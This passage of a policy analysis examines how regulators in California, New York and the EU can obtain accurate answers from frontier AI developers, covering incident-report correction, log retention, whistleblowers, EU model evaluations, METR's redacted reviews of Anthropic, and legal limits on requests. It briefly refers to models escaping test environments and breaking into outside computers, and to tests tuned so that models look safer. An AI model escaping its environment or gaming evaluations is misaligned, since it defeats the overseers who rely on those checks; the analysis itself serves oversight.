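New York's act, like California's, lets a developer choose whether to amend an incident report after learning more. The New York act's only explicit penalty for failing to correct false information, $1,000 a day, applies to a separate disclosure statement that gives the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people. It does not cover a developer that leaves an error in an incident report, such as a wrong account of an escaped model. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require developers to correct their incident reports.

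A duty to correct answers should have a deadline, such as five working days after anyone who contributed to the answer learns that it is wrong. The penalty for an error that the company corrects should be much lower than for one that the regulator discovers. Otherwise, a company that finds a mistake has good reason not to report it.

Regulators can check an old answer only if the records behind it still exist. California and New York both require developers to keep the unredacted originals of published documents for five years, but neither act requires them to keep the logs behind an incident report. The EU has five years to impose a fine for a false answer, and certain steps by the Commission restart that period, up to a total of ten years. That time is of little use if the company deleted its logs after one year. Keeping every transcript for ten years might be expensive for a company that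 produces hundreds of millions of them. A request could instead require the company to keep the full logs of every case it reported, every result its search returned and a random sample of the rest.

Neither state act expressly lets the office that receives incident reports demand more detail. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies need investigative powers because they often will not know what to ask until after a serious event. In the EU, a follow-up request for information also restarts the five-year clock.

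### Employees who know better

An employee may be the only person outside management who can tell that an answer is false. California's act forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

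A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the test servers and notices that the company reported too few escapes might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed contractors from the act's protection, according to the California Assembly committee. This gap is unfortunate because an outside partner built the exercises in which all four of Anthropic's break-ins occurred.

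An employee cannot recognise a false answer without seeing it. Incident reports are confidential, and a company may show them only to its lawyers and senior managers. A regulator could require the developer to send the final answer to everyone who supplied facts for it, along with the address of the official who receives complaints.

### The EU's power to test the model

The EU can check some answers without relying on the company's records. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may conduct its own evaluation of a model to assess compliance if the information it obtained by request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. A vague answer can therefore lead to an evaluation, which is more intrusive than a second request for information.

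The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission must specify the access it wants, which may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation
- any access that the provider gives its own employees

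The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. With those logs, the provider might learn which questions the evaluators ask and prepare the model for them.

Suppose a developer reports that its model gives dangerous help in response to 1% of a certain kind of prompt. The Commission sends the model 500 prompts of that kind and receives 40 dangerous answers. A 1% rate would produce about five, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The developer could still argue that the Commission's prompts were harder than its own. To prevent this dispute, the Commission should also ask for the test prompts behind the 1% figure in its original information request.

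Testing a model is less useful for checking what it did in the past. An evaluator can find out whether a model can escape from a test environment today, but not how many times it escaped in May. To count past escapes, the Commission needs the developer's logs, which the regulation's list of possible forms of access does not mention by name. The Commission should request the logs under Article 91.

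The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The regulation requires it to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection, but the people with the most experience of testing frontier models have often gained it by working with developers. A recent contract is not an automatic bar, so the Commission can still appoint an evaluator who has one if the alternatives lack the skill.

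Other provisions make a false answer riskier. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case, if there is initial evidence of an infringement. A company that receives preliminary findings against it has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, and its reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading". The page limit stops a company from overwhelming officials with argument, although the annexes of supporting evidence have no fixed limit.

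A developer can decline voluntary testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic did not submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. By contrast, a provider that refused the Commission access after a formal decision under Article 92 could face the same maximum fine as one that lied.

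### When not looking is safest

Large developers send California summaries of "any assessment" they have made of the risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise.

Suppose an assessment would cost Northfield $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that, once reported, would cost $30 million in delays. The expected cost is $1 million plus $6 million, or $7 million. Skipping the assessment costs nothing unless something goes wrong. Northfield might still do the assessment to find a dangerous flaw before it causes a disaster, but the reporting duty gives it a reason not to.

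California's act partly deals with this, because a court can fine a large developer for not following its own safety framework, which must cover internal use. But the developer can write a framework that promises only a brief assessment once a year. It can also replace the default three-month schedule for sending summaries with any reasonable schedule it chooses, whereas New York's office has to agree to a different schedule.

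Arnold and Llerena's main remedy is to set minimum requirements for the assessment itself. A law could require an assessment every quarter, specify the dangers it must cover and set a minimum number of test runs. The agency will notice a skipped assessment because no report arrives, whereas it might never discover a hidden result. This makes the duty easy to enforce, but the fine still has to be large enough to deter developers from skipping the assessment. At California's maximum of $1 million, Northfield would save $6 million by skipping it and paying the fine.

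Minimum requirements also address a less obvious form of the problem, in which a developer runs every required test but makes little effort to bring out the model's full abilities, and then truthfully reports reassuring scores. To guard against this, an agency could require developers to give the model the same tools and computing budget in safety tests as their own staff give it for difficult work.

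Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding a problem. This would work better for the public than for the regulator, because an agency cannot ask an anonymous company follow-up questions. With only a handful of frontier developers, officials might also guess which company wrote a report. It would be better for the agency to receive named reports and publish anonymous totals, as California's annual report will do. The agency could also promise not to fine a company for a danger that the company found and reported itself.

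### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let the research organisation METR investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company supplied data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, according to METR's account, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

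METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included its conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said other developers could use the information to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

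The missing evidence matters. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion. Without it, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that depended on it most.

The public and private versions of an answer can differ, as they did in Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

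The public sentence was defensible because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have imagined a factor further below 2. This mattered because a doubling was part of the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A regulator can avoid this kind of answer by asking for the central estimate and its range instead of asking whether the company has passed a threshold.

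A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, giving the same reason. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the case against publishing the report does not rule out sharing it confidentially with a committee.

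Byrne's distinction is useful to drafters because the danger of helping competitors is a reason to keep information out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator that can keep it secure. A leaked forecast could help every other developer, so an agency that wants such material needs secure systems and a short list of people who may read it. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

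### Rules for redactions

METR's other work for developers shows how much outside checks can vary. The table compares three of its assessments of Anthropic, including *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and METR's published summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026).

| Assessment | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
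|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of METR's own testing | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

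Evaluators had the deepest access in the November assessment, which also had the most evidence removed before publication. This is unsurprising, because an evaluator who sees only a prepared report has fewer secrets to reveal. A developer that describes its answers as "independently reviewed" should therefore have to state what the reviewer saw and who could change the text.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that is a useful model. It says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. From a statement like this, readers can learn whether a redaction matters without seeing what was redacted.

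In formal proceedings, the EU's regulation goes further by letting the Commission require a company to justify its claim to secrecy for each document or part of a document, and to supply a short public description of everything it has redacted. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Each unnecessary redaction therefore creates more work for the company.

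The redaction rules in California's and New York's acts do not expressly entitle officials to see the unredacted documents. An earlier version of New York's act would have given state officials unredacted safety protocols on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). A drafter could restore that rule in one sentence.

### Limits on EU requests

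Under Article 91, a request must be necessary and state its purpose. The EU's highest court took similar conditions seriously in a case about cement.

In 2011, the European Commission suspected several cement companies of restricting trade and sharing markets, and sent them a very long questionnaire under its competition powers. HeidelbergCement challenged the decision requiring it to answer, and the Court of Justice annulled that decision in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The Commission had described the suspected infringement too briefly and vaguely for the company to tell why the Commission needed so much information. The court expected more precision because the Commission had already been investigating for more than two years.

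That case concerned competition law, but a developer could make the same argument about a request under Article 91. "To assess compliance with the AI Act" would be a risky purpose to state for a questionnaire with 100 questions. A safer one would be "to assess whether Northfield met its duty to report serious incidents, following published reports that its models entered outside computers in June 2026". Each question should relate to that purpose. An official who also wants to ask about training data should state a second purpose or send a second request.

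EU law also limits questions that amount to demanding a confession. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the court held that the Commission could compel a company to supply facts and documents in a competition investigation, even if they might be used against it, but could not force the company to admit the infringement that the Commission had to prove. The question "On what date did each employee on the security team learn of the June incident?" is therefore less open to legal challenge than "Why did Northfield fail to report the June incident?", and it is also harder to evade.

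### Limits on American subpoenas and forms

American agencies can demand information more freely. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were obeying an earlier court decree. The producers objected that the agency was fishing for evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the order, ruling that an agency may investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

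A company can also object that a request is too burdensome, but it rarely wins on that ground alone. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court expected companies to bear some burden and would intervene only if compliance threatened to seriously disrupt or hinder their normal operations. Anthropic would struggle to make that argument about a search of its transcripts, since it has already searched about 481 million of them, but a small developer might succeed. An agency can prepare for the objection by limiting the dates and systems a search must cover, and by accepting a sample where a full search would be disproportionate.

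The Paperwork Reduction Act is a more routine obstacle, but often a slower one. A federal agency generally needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency must normally invite public comments for 60 days, then for another 30 days while the office reviews the form. Without a valid approval number, the agency cannot penalise a company for not answering. An approval lasts up to three years, and significant changes to the form also need approval, which makes it harder to replace outdated questions.

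The FTC sent its 2025 chatbot order to seven companies, which is below the ten-respondent threshold, but an AI regulator could not always rely on asking so few. Under the budget office's rules, questions addressed to all or most of an industry are presumed to involve ten or more respondents, even if the industry has only five large firms. The act exempts investigations of particular companies, so an agency can ask one developer about a known incident without waiting for approval. The act does not apply to state agencies.

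### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts apply a lenient test when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. They are much stricter if a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

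*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social-media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The state would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take a position on politically charged questions. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce them.

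The provisions also demanded statistics about posts in each category, and a company could not count hate speech without deciding what hate speech was. Asking for numbers therefore does not always protect a request from legal challenge. The court suggested less intrusive alternatives, such as disclosing a sample of removed posts without explaining why they were removed. A sample may therefore be legally safer than an explanation, as well as harder to slant if the regulator chooses the posts.

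Keeping the answers confidential may not be enough to protect a request from a First Amendment challenge either. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The state could obtain the assessments on request but had to keep them confidential. The court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it made companies give opinions about the harm their services might do.

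California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had described its trade secrets mostly in general terms and had not shown which ones the law would make it reveal. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

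Mandatory AI incident reports are easier to defend in court than the reports in *X Corp.* because they contain facts that few people would call politically controversial, such as the time at which a model entered an outside computer. California and New York also require companies to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Those summaries are more open to legal challenge, because experts disagree about how likely such catastrophes are and a summary may require the company to take a side.

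### Requests most open to challenge

Regulators risk a legal challenge mainly when they ask for too much without saying why, or require a company to publish its opinions. A single-case request is hard to challenge as a burden, and a worst-cases request is nearly as safe if severity is measured by a fact, such as the amount of data copied. A complete-list request is easier to challenge, but mostly because of how the regulator defines its subject and period.

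| Request | Likely objection | Drafting that reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Supply all documents about model safety" | Too broad in the US, unnecessary in the EU | Name the incident, the dates and the teams |
| "List every unsafe action by a model" | Too indefinite, and "unsafe" is a matter of opinion | List every action of a kind that the logs record |
| "Publish your view of the catastrophic risks from your models" | Compelled opinion in the US | Ask for test results and counts, and collect opinions only where the agency needs them |
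| "Explain why you broke the reporting rule" | Forced admission in the EU | Ask who knew what, and when |
| The same form for every frontier developer | No valid approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act | Seek approval before the form is needed |

If a company sues, numbering the questions and giving a reason for each may also allow a court to strike out one question and leave the rest in force. A defective statement of purpose at the top of the request, however, can invalidate every question under it.
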